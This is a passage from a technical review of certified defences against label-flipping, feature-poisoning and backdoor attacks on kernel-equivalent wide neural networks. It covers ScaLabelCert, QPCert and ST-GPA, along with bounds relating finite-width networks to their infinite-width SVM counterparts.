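| 90° | −1 | 0.318 | −0.318 | 6.52 |
| 120° | −1 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 5.94 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3.58 |

The largest row sum is 6.52, so C can be at most 1/6.52, or about 0.153. The contributions add up to 3.89, and an attack has to flip labels whose contributions total more than half of that, about 1.94. The largest contribution is 1.603, so even flipping that label leaves the total at 0.68 and the prediction unchanged. Flipping the labels at −30° and 30° together brings the total to −2.52, so the attacker needs two flips and the certified radius is 1.

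The negative label at 120° supports the positive prediction because the kernel value between that training point and the test point is also negative. The label at 90° opposes the prediction, so flipping it would help the defender.

C can be somewhat larger if the budget is fixed in advance, because only labellings within that budget matter. In this example, with a budget of one flip, no training point has a margin above 1 as long as C is at most about 0.189. The proof that one flip is harmless therefore still holds at C = 0.18, although the theorem no longer covers every labelling.

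### Several classes

With K classes, ScaLabelCert trains one SVM per class against all the others, as LabelCert does. The condition on C does not involve the labels, so it covers all K SVMs. The score of class $c$ can be written as the sum of $Q_{ti}$ over the training points labelled $c$. This sum differs from the score with labels of +1 and −1 only by a factor of 2 and a constant shared by all classes, so it ranks the classes in the same order.

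The prediction changes only if a rival class scores higher than the predicted one. For a given rival, each label has a change that helps the attacker most, and that change narrows the gap between the two scores by a known amount.

| Current label | If $Q_{ti}$ is positive | If $Q_{ti}$ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Change to the rival: gap closes by $2Q_{ti}$ | Leave |
| Rival | Leave | Change to the predicted class: gap closes by $2\lvert Q_{ti}\rvert$ |
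| Any other class | Change to the rival: gap closes by $Q_{ti}$ | Change to the predicted class: gap closes by $\lvert Q_{ti}\rvert$ |

The algorithm sorts these amounts and adds them up until they exceed the gap. It repeats this for each rival, takes the smallest number of flips and subtracts 1. A third class might overtake both of the others along the way, but the count for that class would be no higher, so the minimum over all rivals is exact. The algorithm takes on the order of $Km\log m$ operations.

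Suppose the six training points belong to three classes: A at −30° and 30°, B at 60° and 90°, and C at 120° and 180°. At the test point, A has a score of 3.21, B has 1.26 and C has −0.06, so A leads B by 1.95. Relabelling the point at 30° from A to B reduces that lead by 3.21, so one flip is enough to change the prediction and the certified radius is 0.

Forcing one particular wrong class is harder, because the target has to beat every other class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe this problem as NP-hard and only bound the number of flips needed. The procedure above gives the lower bound, and a second greedy attack gives the upper bound. This attack recalculates the leading class after every flip and takes on the order of $m^2$ operations.

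For one CIFAR-10 image, computing the exact certificate requires sorting at most 50,000 numbers nine times, which takes a fraction of a second. LabelCert's exact program for the same dataset would have about 1.5 million binary variables.

### Kernel regression

The greedy attack works for any classifier whose score is a fixed linear function of the labels, and kernel regression has this property at every regularisation strength. Its score is

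$$f(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w=(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}Q_{\cdot t},$$

where $Q_{\cdot t}$ is the column of kernel values between the training points and $t$. Replacing $Q_{ti}$ with $w_i$ in the algorithms above gives an exact certificate, with no condition like the one on C. The same holds if training with the squared loss stops early.

The training kernel requires the most computation. The SVM vote only uses kernel values between the test points and the training points. Computing the weights $w$ also requires the full matrix $Q$ and solving a linear system with it, which takes on the order of $m^3$ operations. The matrix and its factorisation do not depend on the labels or the test point, so they only need to be computed once for the whole test set. Mohgaonkar and colleagues considered even this too much computation for all of CIFAR-10 or MNIST. They certified a single kernel-regression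 model only on MNIST 1-vs-7, the task of telling ones from sevens, which has about 13,000 training images.

For their CIFAR-10 architecture, a standard identity avoids the problem. The network has no non-linearity, so without bias terms its kernel is $2\,x\cdot x'$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, then

$$(2XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,2Xt=2X\,(2X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}\,t .$$

The matrix on the right has one row and column per feature instead of one per training image, so certifying a regression model on all 50,000 labels would take little computation.

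### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Before any training on labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues converted the images into features using networks that others had trained without labels. For MNIST they used RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 they used SimCLR, which learns to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. They then fed these features into an infinitely wide network. For MNIST, this network was convolutional, with one layer and no pooling. For CIFAR-10, it was fully connected, with one hidden layer and no non-linearity.

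On CIFAR-10, a single SVM trained on the whole dataset kept "non-trivial" certified accuracy for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An attacker could put all of those flips in one class, changing a fifth of its 5,000 labels. On MNIST 1-vs-7, a single kernel-regression model still had close to 80% certified accuracy at a flip budget where the best ensemble of separately trained models had none. The paper also presents curves of results for single SVMs certified on ten-class MNIST and MNIST 1-vs-7.

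The certified radius of this kind of classifier on CIFAR-10 has an upper limit. Suppose an attacker takes the 2,500 training images that contribute most to the predicted class and relabels them as a rival class. The predicted class keeps the weaker half of its support and the rival gains the stronger half, so the rival ties or wins if its score was not negative to begin with. Apart from ties, 2,500 flips (5% of the labels) are therefore always enough against such a rival, and a radius of 1,000 is 40% of the possible maximum.

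These certificates are sample-wise, and a single set of 1,000 flips would probably change far fewer predictions. ScaLabelCert has no collective version. Equal weights would simplify the collective integer program, but a solver would still have to search for the set of flips that changes the most predictions.

### What the CIFAR-10 certificate covers

The SimCLR network does most of the image recognition, and the certificate does not cover its training. This omission is legitimate for label-flipping attacks, because the network is trained without labels. But the images must be trustworthy, since an attacker who could alter some of them before the features were learned might change every feature vector, and therefore every kernel value in the proof.

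The part that learns from labels is very simple. With the kernel $2\,x\cdot x'$, the score of class $c$ is proportional to

$$t\cdot\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}x_i ,$$

so training consists of adding up the feature vectors of each class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so the classifier picks the class whose average feature vector has the largest inner product with the test image's features. Anyone can compute this classifier directly, and the certificate then applies to it exactly, with no need for an infinitely wide network.

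Decay of the output weights may replace the NTK with the Gaussian process kernel. In a network without a non-linearity, however, the two kernels differ only by a factor of 2, so they give the same vote and the same certified radius.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that the small-C SVM and kernel regression are both weighted nearest-neighbour classifiers, in which $Q_{ti}$ or $w_i$ is the weight of neighbour $i$. Their method can therefore certify any such classifier with fixed weights, whether or not the weights come from a neural network. In the SVM, however, every training point contributes to the prediction, including distant ones, and the weights cannot adjust to the data.

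The vote therefore favours large classes. Suppose there are 90 positive training points, all 60° from the test point, and 10 negative ones, all 30° away. With the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, the positive points contribute 84.8 and the negative points 16.0, so the vote is positive although every negative point is closer. Changing this prediction would take 37 flips, so its certified radius is 36. The problem hardly arises with MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose classes are balanced or nearly so. In the vehicle dataset from *Poisoned Acoustics*, where only about 3% of the examples are trucks, a small-C vote might well miss most of the trucks and still have large certified radii.

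### What strong regularisation gains and costs

Mohgaonkar and colleagues defend the small C on grounds of robustness. A smaller C favours a wider margin and limits the influence of any one training point, which may be corrupted, so a developer worried about false labels would want strong regularisation anyway. The researchers accept that a small C may not give the best clean accuracy, but argue that accuracy remains competitive.

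Their evidence comes from CIFAR-10. They trained single classifiers on random subsets of several sizes, with five class-balanced draws per size, and measured accuracy on the full test set over a range of values of C. They also ran five-fold cross-validation for ensembles. Accuracy is constant up to the threshold, as the theorem predicts. They plot the comparison but do not quantify the accuracy lost.

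They left MNIST out of this comparison because its threshold is around 100, which they consider large. But a threshold of 100 only means that the largest row sum is about 0.01. Multiplying the kernel by 10,000 would lower the threshold to 0.01 without changing the classifier for values of C below the threshold. The high threshold is therefore little evidence of how much accuracy a larger C would gain on MNIST.

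A prediction can be vulnerable to flipped labels even under strong regularisation. In the three-point example used for LabelCert, with positive labels at −30° and 30° and a negative one at 90°, a single flip changes the prediction at C = 0.5. At C = 0.25 all the weights are equal, but flipping either positive label still changes the total from 2.89 to −0.32.

In kernel regression, λ has a similar role to 1/C. When λ is very large, $(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, so the weights are nearly proportional to the kernel values and the classifier becomes the same vote as the small-C SVM. When λ is small, the model fits the training labels closely and may rely heavily on a few of them. The table shows this for the two-class version of the six-point example. A single flip changes the prediction if one label provides more than half of the score.

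| λ | Score | Largest contribution | Its share of the score | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.086 | 0.608 | 56% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.126 | 0.540 | 48% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.406 | 44% | 1 |
| Very large | 3.887/λ | 1.603/λ | 41% | 1 |

Mohgaonkar and colleagues saw the same tendency in models trained on subsets of the image datasets. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and λ = 0.0001 on MNIST, a few flipped labels could easily change a model's prediction, even when the model had been trained on a large part of the data. The models were much more robust at λ = 10 or 100 on CIFAR-10 and at λ = 0.1 on MNIST.

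A formula from Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, helps to explain why. Suppose that $m_p$ mislabelled training points lie very close together, with a kernel value of $k$ among themselves and $k_0$ with a test point, and that other training points hardly affect what they do to that test point. If their false label is $y_p$, they change its score by about

$$\Delta f=k_0\,y_p\,\frac{m_p}{\lambda+k\,m_p}.$$

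The largest possible effect is $k_0/k$. With $k=2$ and λ = 0.1, one false label produces 95% of it. With λ = 100, one label produces 2%, and the attacker needs 50 false labels to reach half. The formula is an approximation for one kind of attack, not a certificate.

Granziol also proves that penalizing the model's sensitivity to its inputs weakens such attacks but always worsens the fit to the training data. For a linear kernel, this penalty is equivalent to a larger λ. In experiments with finite-width deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty made backdoor attacks less successful but always reduced test accuracy.

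### Were the synthetic-graph certificates already in this regime?

Sabanayagam and colleagues used C = 0.001 for most one-hidden-layer graph models on their synthetic graphs. At that value, the theorem applies if no row sum exceeds 1,000. The row sums can be estimated from the recipe for one of the two kinds of graph, a block model with 200 nodes.

Each node has seven features with variance 1 around a small class mean, so the squared length of its feature vector averages between 7 and 8. The graph convolutional network for these graphs averages the features of neighbouring nodes, so no averaged vector is longer than the longest original one. With the kernel scaling used above, two nodes with identical feature vectors of squared length 7.5 have a kernel value of 15. Even if all 20 labelled nodes had that same vector, each row sum would be only 300. With a squared length of 20, which no more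 than a few of the 200 nodes should exceed, each row sum would still be 800.

The condition therefore almost certainly held for this model, and the greedy algorithm would have given the same sample-wise certificates without an integer program. It probably did not hold for every other model. APPNP on the same graphs had C = 0.5, which limits row sums to 2, but even two nodes with perpendicular feature vectors have a kernel value of about 2.4. The estimate is also less reliable for GIN, a graph model that sums neighbours' features instead of averaging them.

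The choice of C on these graphs supports the view that strong regularisation need not reduce accuracy much. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose the smallest C whose validation accuracy was within one standard deviation of the best. On the real graphs, they mostly chose the C with the best validation accuracy. Those values were often much larger, though the kernels there have a different scale.

The estimate also narrows down the possible causes of the unexplained plateau in the collective certificates. The graph convolutional network shows a clear plateau on the block-model graphs at a value of C where label flips almost certainly leave the dual variables unchanged. Shifts in those variables during retraining therefore cannot cause that plateau, which must come from the kernel values and the clean labels.

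## Certifying against altered inputs and backdoors

Flipping labels leaves the kernel unchanged, but editing training inputs changes it, so kernel values that LabelCert treats as constants become unknowns. A backdoor attacker also edits the test input, which changes its kernel value with every training point. Gosch and colleagues certify against both attacks with QPCert, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Like LabelCert, QPCert solves a mixed-integer linear program, but its certificate is incomplete.

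### What the attacker may change

The attacker may move each point in an untrusted set by at most δ, and all labels stay correct. QPCert does not cover the many backdoor attacks that also give the altered examples the attacker's target label.

The defender has to know which points are trustworthy. In the experiments, the untrusted set was a random sample, redrawn for each seed. A result for 10% covers an attacker who controls that tenth of the points, but not one who picks the most damaging tenth. A defender can cover the second attacker by treating every point as untrusted, which is sound but pessimistic because the program then lets the attacker alter all the points together.

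Write $\tilde Q$ for the kernel after the attack, $A(Q)$ for all the kernels the attacker can produce, and $S(\tilde Q)$ for the optimal dual variables under $\tilde Q$. The worst-case margin is

$$\min_{\tilde Q\in A(Q),\;\alpha\in S(\tilde Q)}\;\hat y_t\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,\alpha_i\,\tilde Q_{ti}.$$

A backdoor needs no separate formula. If the attacker can also edit the test input, the values $\tilde Q_{ti}$ simply have wider ranges.

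### From altered inputs to kernel intervals

QPCert starts by bounding the inner product of every pair of inputs. The table gives the largest possible change in $x_i\cdot x_j$ for three ways of measuring δ, where $d$ is the number of features.

| δ limits | Only $x_i$ altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | $\delta\lVert x_j\rVert_2$ | $\delta(\lVert x_i\rVert_2+\lVert x_j\rVert_2)+\delta^2$ |
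| Largest change to any feature | $\delta\lVert x_j\rVert_1$ | $\delta(\lVert x_i\rVert_1+\lVert x_j\rVert_1)+d\,\delta^2$ |
| Sum of the changes to all features | $\delta\lVert x_j\rVert_\infty$ | $\delta(\lVert x_i\rVert_\infty+\lVert x_j\rVert_\infty)+\delta^2$ |

Setting $j=i$ in the last column bounds the increase in an input's squared length. The bound on the decrease omits the final term. A limit on the change to each feature allows a large total change when there are many features. For an input of length 1 with 384 features, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ can be as high as 19.6, so changing each feature by 0.01 can shift an inner product by almost 0.2.

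For a fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer, let $\Sigma_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$, or $x_i\cdot x_j+1$ if the layer has biases, and let $s=\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}}$. The kernel is

$$Q_{ij}=\Sigma_{ij}\,\kappa_0(\Sigma_{ij}/s)+s\,\kappa_1(\Sigma_{ij}/s).$$

The second term increases with both $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $s$, because its derivatives are $\kappa_0(\rho)$ and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\pi$, where $\rho=\Sigma_{ij}/s$. The function $\kappa_0$ increases with the correlation $\rho$. With bars below and above for lower and upper limits, and $\underline\Sigma$ not negative, this gives

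$$\underline Q=\underline\Sigma\,\kappa_0(\underline\Sigma/\overline s)+\underline s\,\kappa_1(\underline\Sigma/\underline s),\qquad \overline Q=\overline\Sigma\,\kappa_0(\overline\Sigma/\underline s)+\overline s\,\kappa_1(\overline\Sigma/\overline s).$$

Any ratio above 1 is replaced by 1. If $\underline\Sigma$ is negative, it must be multiplied by the largest possible value of $\kappa_0$ instead of the smallest to get the lower limit. For deeper networks, the same calculation is repeated layer by layer, and the intervals widen with each layer.

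Gosch and colleagues bound the two parts of $\kappa_1$ separately, which gives looser limits because the two parts cannot both reach their extremes at the same correlation. Their printed formula for the upper limit takes the arccosine at the smallest correlation instead of the largest. This is probably a misprint, but anyone programming the method should correct it, because the printed value is not always an upper bound.

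Suppose a network has no biases, and a training point and a test point both have length 1 and are 60° apart. If the attacker can move the training point by a straight-line distance of up to 0.1, the two points' inner product lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the training point's squared length lies between 0.8 and 1.21.

| | Lowest kernel value | Highest kernel value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.942 | 0.942 |
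| True range under attack | 0.784 | 1.107 |
| Limits from the formulas above | 0.761 | 1.144 |
| Procedure of Gosch and colleagues, corrected | 0.660 | 1.308 |

The formulas above are still slightly loose. The lower limit, for example, uses the smallest inner product in both terms, but the greatest length in one and the smallest in the other, and no single altered input has both lengths. The interval from the published procedure is twice as wide as the true range, so a tighter bound on the kernel would improve the certificate without changing the integer program.

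### From intervals to an integer program

As in LabelCert, the SVM's optimality conditions replace training, and either-or variables with big-M constants express complementary slackness. The labels are now constants, but the conditions contain products $\alpha_j\tilde Q_{ij}$ of two continuous unknowns. QPCert replaces each product with a new variable $Z_{ij}$ and requires

$$\alpha_j\,\underline Q_{ij}\;\le\;Z_{ij}\;\le\;\alpha_j\,\overline Q_{ij}.$$

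The program then minimises $\hat y_t\sum_i y_iZ_{ti}$ subject to

$$y_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}y_j\,Z_{ij}=1+u_i-v_i$$

and the same conditions on $u_i$, $v_i$ and $\alpha_i$ as before. The big-M constants come from the ends of the kernel intervals. With $m$ labelled points, there are $(m+1)^2+5m$ variables, of which $2m$ are binary. For 20 labels, that is 541 variables, including 40 binary ones.

The inequalities on $Z_{ij}$ are exact for a single kernel entry that is free to take any value in its interval, because any allowed $Z_{ij}$ with a positive $\alpha_j$ corresponds to the kernel value $Z_{ij}/\alpha_j$, which lies in the interval. The looseness comes from treating the entries as independent. When an input is altered, its kernel values with all the other points change together, but the program allows each value to be at the worst end of its interval regardless of the rest. It even allows $\tilde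 Q_{ij}$ and $\tilde Q_{ji}$ to differ, although they are the same number.

A robust prediction can fail to get a certificate. In a small example, the network has no non-linearity, its kernel is $2\,x\cdot x'$, and C = 0.25. A positive training point lies at 0° and a negative one at 30°, both of length 1. The test input starts at 0°, and for simplicity the attacker edits only this input, by at most 0.1. Both training points have weight C, so the score is 0.067. Each kernel value can change by 0.2. The program lowers the positive point's kernel value and raises the negative point's by that amount, which gives a margin of −0.033 and no certificate. But the training points are only 30° apart, so moving the test input directly away from one also moves it away from the other. The best real attack lowers the score only to 0.041, so the prediction is robust.

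The kernel in this example has no non-linearity, and each of its two intervals is as narrow as possible. Gosch and colleagues prove that their kernel bounds are tight for linear activations, meaning that some inputs and attacks reach them. The example shows that the certificate can be inexact even when the bounds on each kernel entry are tight.

When there are several classes, QPCert solves a separate program for each class's SVM, as the relaxed version of LabelCert does. This makes the certificate looser still, because the attacker can alter the inputs differently in each program.

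### When the weights cannot move

The small-C theorem behind ScaLabelCert also simplifies the problem for altered inputs, because its proof works for any kernel matrix. If C times the largest absolute row sum is at most 1 for every kernel the attacker can produce, the dual variables always all equal C. The score of a test point is then $C\sum_i y_i\,Q(t,\tilde x_i)$, where $\tilde x_i$ is the altered training input.

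In a fully connected network with an unaltered test input, each term of that sum depends on only one training input. The attacker can therefore choose the worst change to each input separately, and the results add up exactly. If the defender knows the true range of each kernel value, the certificate is exact and needs no integer program. The defender also no longer has to know which points are untrusted. If an attacker can alter any $k$ points, the defender only has to sort the possible reductions and add up the largest $k$.

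For the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel without biases and a test input of length 1, moving a training point a straight-line distance δ changes the kernel value by at most about 2.03δ. In the six-point example used for ScaLabelCert, the contributions add up to 3.89. Moving all six training points by 0.1 lowers that total by at most 1.22, so the prediction stays the same if C is at most 0.069. Flipping only the label at 30° lowers the total by 3.2. In this example, small changes to inputs are therefore a much weaker attack than false labels, and a certificate against one is little evidence of robustness to the other.

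This argument fails for backdoors because the altered test input appears in every term. It also fails for graph networks, where one node's features affect the kernel values of its neighbours.

### Results by attack setting

Gosch and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on node classification. The attacker alters either labelled or unlabelled nodes, and in the backdoor versions also alters the test node. Altering unlabelled nodes can affect a graph network's training because the network mixes their features into those of the labelled nodes. A fully connected network doesn't use unlabelled nodes in training, so altering them can only affect its predictions on the altered nodes.

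For the citation network Cora-ML, the researchers used a language model to turn each paper's abstract into 384 numerical features. They also used two-class versions of Cora-ML and of WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, with 20 labelled nodes each, and synthetic block-model graphs with 80 labelled nodes out of 200. All results are for infinitely wide networks, and the main ones assume a limit on how much any single feature can change. The table compares the certified accuracy of the graph networks with that of the fully connected network.

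| Attack | Data and share of eligible nodes untrusted | Graph networks compared with the fully connected one |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled nodes | Two-class Cora-ML and WikiCS, 10% and 100% | All higher |
| Unlabelled nodes | Two-class Cora-ML, 10%; synthetic, 20% | Nearly all higher for δ up to 0.1 |
| Unlabelled nodes and test node | Two-class Cora-ML, 10%; synthetic, 20% | Most clearly higher |
| Unlabelled nodes | Seven-class Cora-ML, 5% | Only SGC higher |

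Averaging probably explains much of the advantage when only labelled nodes are altered. In two-class Cora-ML, a node has about four neighbours on average, and nearly all of them are unlabelled. A graph convolutional network that averages a node with its neighbours therefore shrinks a labelled node's change to about a fifth of its size, while a fully connected network receives the full change. GIN and GraphSAGE, which add features instead of averaging them, had the lowest certified accuracy of the graph networks in every setting.

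The same mixing lets the attacker affect many nodes by altering a few. On two-class WikiCS, altering just 2% of the unlabelled nodes sharply reduced the graph networks' certified accuracy at larger δ. On the synthetic graphs, adding links improved a graph convolutional network's certified accuracy for δ below 0.05 and greatly reduced it above that. An APPNP parameter sets how much weight a node's own features get. On two-class Cora-ML with altered unlabelled nodes, a higher weight improved certified accuracy for δ above 0.1 and reduced it for smaller δ.

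These comparisons are less reliable than LabelCert's because QPCert is incomplete. Gosch and colleagues suspect that SGC does well partly because it has no ReLU, which makes its kernel bounds tighter. They also found that C had little effect on accuracy but could strongly affect certified robustness.

To measure how loose the certificate is, they ran a gradient-based attack that differentiates through the SVM's training. On the synthetic graphs with 20% of the nodes untrusted, the attack's success came close to the certified limit for small δ, but the gap between them widened as δ grew. The true limit lies somewhere in that gap, and a stronger attack might close part of it.

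It is also hard to say how a given δ limits a real attacker. Someone who rewrites an abstract edits its words, and a small edit can move the features by an unknown amount. If the feature vectors have length 1, a change of 0.1 to all 384 features has a length of 1.96, almost twice that of the vector. The certificate covers any edit that keeps the features within δ, but a defender would have to find out which edits those are.

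Certifying one node of two-class Cora-ML or a synthetic graph typically took several seconds to a minute on one processor. With seven classes and 140 labels, each node took a minute to ten hours on two processors, and the researchers certified only 100 test nodes. Certified radii were also smaller than with two classes.

No earlier certificate covered bounded changes to node features during training, so Gosch and colleagues had no baseline to compare against. Earlier certificates that analyse the training of a specific model covered decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and naive Bayes, but not neural networks. Certificates that allow arbitrary changes to each point would give zero certified accuracy when every labelled node is untrusted, whereas QPCert still certified some predictions for small enough δ.

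### Changes to the graph

An attacker who adds or deletes links also changes a graph network's kernel, because the matrix $S$ that encodes the graph appears several times in the kernel's formula. QPCert treats $S$ as fixed, and Gosch and colleagues left attacks on $S$ as an open problem.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, certified against such attacks without using a kernel. Their method, ST-GPA, divides the graph's links among $k$ groups, trains a separate network of ordinary width on each group, and takes a majority vote. It assigns each link to a group by hashing the features of the two nodes the link connects, so adding or deleting one link affects only one network. If 500 of 800 networks vote for a class and 200 for the runner-up, any 149 such changes leave the prediction unchanged. Dividing the labels the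 same way certifies against label flips, and dividing both links and labels certifies against a combined attack. The features must be trustworthy, because altering them could move links between groups.

Ordinary graphs have too few links for this to work directly. On Cora-ML, dividing the links among more than 50 groups leaves almost none in any group. ST-GPA adds artificial links between nodes that a first network assigns to the same class with high confidence, and it adds artificial labels in a similar way. Each network uses only its own group's data for this, so the groups stay independent and the proof still holds.

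A fully connected network ignores links, so changes to them cannot affect it, which makes it a demanding baseline. It reached 74.0% accuracy on Cora-ML and 73.1% on PubMed, a larger citation network. In a comparison of three graph architectures, the ensembles reached about 76% before any attack on the links, so the certificate adds only a few points over ignoring the graph. The earlier method in Li, Pang and colleagues' *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers arbitrary changes to nodes, features and links. When Gosch, Chen and colleagues ran its published code with 60 groups, the method's certified accuracy against link changes was below the fully connected baseline on every dataset they tried.

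Against label flips on two-class Cora-ML, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of test nodes at a budget of 5% of the labels and 36.2% at 10%. LabelCert, a kernel certificate, certified 68.7% and 32.6%. The comparison at 5% is inconclusive because ST-GPA's result has a standard deviation of 17.8 points across runs. Combined attacks are harder to certify against. On the smaller graphs, about ten groups are the practical limit, and certified accuracy was almost useless against even one altered label or link.

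ST-GPA is not exact, although an appendix calls it "exact certification". The proof assumes that every altered link turns one vote from the leading class to the runner-up, but many alterations would not change any vote. The researchers tried an attack designed for a single graph convolutional network on an ensemble of 800, and it had little effect. The attack was not adapted to the ensemble, so this result does not show how loose the certificate is. The method also depends on links mostly joining nodes of the same class. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of links did.

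### Attacks outside the kernel certificates

QPCert covers altered inputs with correct labels, and LabelCert and ScaLabelCert cover false labels with unaltered inputs. None of the three covers an attacker who changes both, or one who adds or removes training points. In their review of related work, Gosch, Chen and colleagues list kernel certificates only for altered features and flipped labels, and note that these apply only at infinite width.

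Added points are difficult for QPCert's program because each one adds a row to the kernel matrix, and the attacker chooses the whole row. With a small C, the problem becomes simple for fully connected networks. If all inputs have length 1 and the ReLU kernel has no biases, an added point can contribute at most 2 to the opposing side, which happens when it is a copy of the test input with a false label. In the six-point example, one such copy lowers the total from 3.89 to 1.89 and a second lowers it to −0.11, so changing the prediction takes two added points. Removing a point only takes away its own contribution, and the attacker would have to remove three to change the prediction. For $m$ training points and up to $k$ additions, the weights stay equal as long as C is at most $1/(2(m+k))$.

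## Bounding the gap between finite and infinite width

A network that someone actually trains has finite width, so its scores differ from those of the SVM in the certificate. The certificate papers all rely on the same bound for this difference. If the narrowest hidden layer has $w$ units, the gap between the two outputs is

$$O\Big(\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt w}\Big)\quad\text{with probability}\quad 1-e^{-\Omega(w)} .$$

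Sabanayagam et al. and Mohgaonkar et al. give this probability, while Gosch et al. say only that the probability approaches 1 as the width $w$ grows. The notation means that the gap is at most $K\ln w/\sqrt w$ once $w$ is large enough, and that this bound fails with probability at most $e^{-cw}$ over the random draw of the starting weights, where $K$ and $c$ are unspecified positive constants.

### Why wide networks are nearly linear

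The bound goes back to Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, who showed that a wide network's second derivatives are much smaller than its first derivatives. Their simplest example has one hidden layer and output weights $v_j$ fixed at +1 or −1:

$$f_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt w}\sum_{j=1}^{w}v_j\,\sigma(\theta_j\cdot x).$$

The gradient with respect to unit $j$'s weights is $v_j\,\sigma'(\theta_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt w$. The squared length of the full gradient is an average over the $w$ units, so it does not shrink with width. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has one block per unit and zeros elsewhere, because changing one unit's weights does not affect the derivatives with respect to another's. Its norm is that of the largest block, which is of order $1/\sqrt w$.

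With tanh activation, whose second derivative is at most 0.77 in absolute value, and inputs of length 1, a network of width 10,000 has a Hessian norm of at most 0.0077. If the norm is at most $h$ and the weights move a distance $R$, the gradient changes by at most $hR$ and the output differs from its linearisation in the weights by at most $hR^2/2$. With 20 training points, C = 0.01 and a penalty on the weights' distance from their initial values, $R$ is at most 0.63, so this network's output stays within about 0.0015 of its linearisation.

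Liu and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks, including convolutional ones, where the width is the number of channels. Within a fixed distance of the starting weights, the Hessian norm is of order $1/\sqrt w$, up to logarithmic factors. The output layer has to be linear, because with a sigmoid output the kernel's change during training does not vanish as the width grows. A single narrow hidden layer in an otherwise wide network generally has a similar effect, even if that layer is linear. The proof also requires a smooth activation, so ReLU networks need a separate argument about how many units switch on or off during training.

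### Two different rates

The main text of Sabanayagam and colleagues gives the rate $\ln w/\sqrt w$, but their Appendix E gives a much faster one. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, it puts the output gap at

$$O\Big(\frac{R^{3L+1}\rho\,\ln w}{C\,w}\Big)$$

and describes this as the same as the bounds of Liu and colleagues. The difference is large:

| Width | $\ln w/\sqrt w$ | $\ln w/w$ |
|---|---|---|
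| 100 | 0.46 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.0069 |
| 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.00092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.000014 |

The slower rate is correct. Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian norm is of order $1/\sqrt w$, not $1/w$, and the finite-width theorem of Chen and colleagues also has $\sqrt w$ in the denominator. The appendix appears to omit the square root by mistake.

The faster rate would be impossible in any case, because a finite network's kernel differs slightly from the infinite-width kernel even before training starts. The finite kernel is an average over $w$ random units, so its error is typically of order $1/\sqrt w$. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this error, because it compares the network with a kernel machine that uses the network's own starting kernel. The certificates use the infinite-width kernel, so they also need a bound on the starting error, such as the one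 Arora and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

The six-point example used for ScaLabelCert illustrates the size of the gap. Flipping the label at −30° lowers the total vote from 3.89 to 0.68, which is still positive, so the infinite-width prediction doesn't change. With the kernel of a network of width $w$ at random initialization, the vote after this flip has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of about $3.1/\sqrt w$. At a width of 100, the standard deviation is 0.31, and the flip changes the prediction for about 1.4% of random networks. At a width of 1,000, the mean is about seven standard deviations above zero, and the chance that the flip changes the prediction is negligible.

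### When a prediction carries over

Let Δ be an upper bound on the gap at the test point for every labelling within the attack budget. If the SVM's worst-case margin is greater than Δ, no allowed attack can change the network's prediction. The budget includes the clean labelling, so the network and the SVM also agree on the original class.

LabelCert's integer program minimises this margin, so its optimum is the number to compare with Δ. If the solver runs out of time, its lower bound on the optimum can be used instead. With several classes, the program minimises the predicted class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Each score can be off by up to Δ, so the lead has to exceed 2Δ.

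An optimum below −Δ can also prove that the finite network is vulnerable. In the three-point example used for LabelCert, the clean score is 1.04, and flipping the first label lowers it to −0.16. If Δ is 0.1, this attack provably works on the finite network. Flipping the second label instead gives −0.08, which is within Δ of zero, so the attack may or may not work on the finite network. QPCert's optimum is only a lower bound on the true margin, so it can prove robustness but not vulnerability.

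The published test checks whether the optimum is above zero, which could make the certificate unsound for a network that is not wide enough. A network with a gap of 0.1 could fail under an attack that leaves the SVM a margin of 0.05, so the test could certify a vulnerable prediction. Sabanayagam and colleagues write that the certificate becomes incomplete for such a network, but that is true only if the certifier requires the margin to exceed Δ. A certifier who records the optimum as well as its sign can apply this stricter test later, once someone has found a value for Δ.

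### How C affects the margin and the gap

At the small values of C that ScaLabelCert uses, the worst-case margin is C times the worst-case vote, so dividing C by 100 also divides the margin by 100. If the gap did not depend on C, the network would then have to be more than 10,000 times as wide for the prediction to carry over. But the formula in Appendix E has C in the denominator, so the gap grows as C shrinks, and the network would have to be even wider.

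The formula seems to mix two conventions. Chen and colleagues multiply the penalty by λ, and their bound on the gap is proportional to 1/λ. Sabanayagam and colleagues multiply the penalty by 1/C, so λ equals 1/C and the bound should be proportional to C. The margin and the bound then shrink together as C decreases, so a small C isn't a problem.

With a penalty on distance from the starting weights, a small C even helps. Suppose that the starting output is zero and that training ends with every training point still short of the margin. The final weights then satisfy

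$$\theta-\theta_0=C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde y_i\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i).$$

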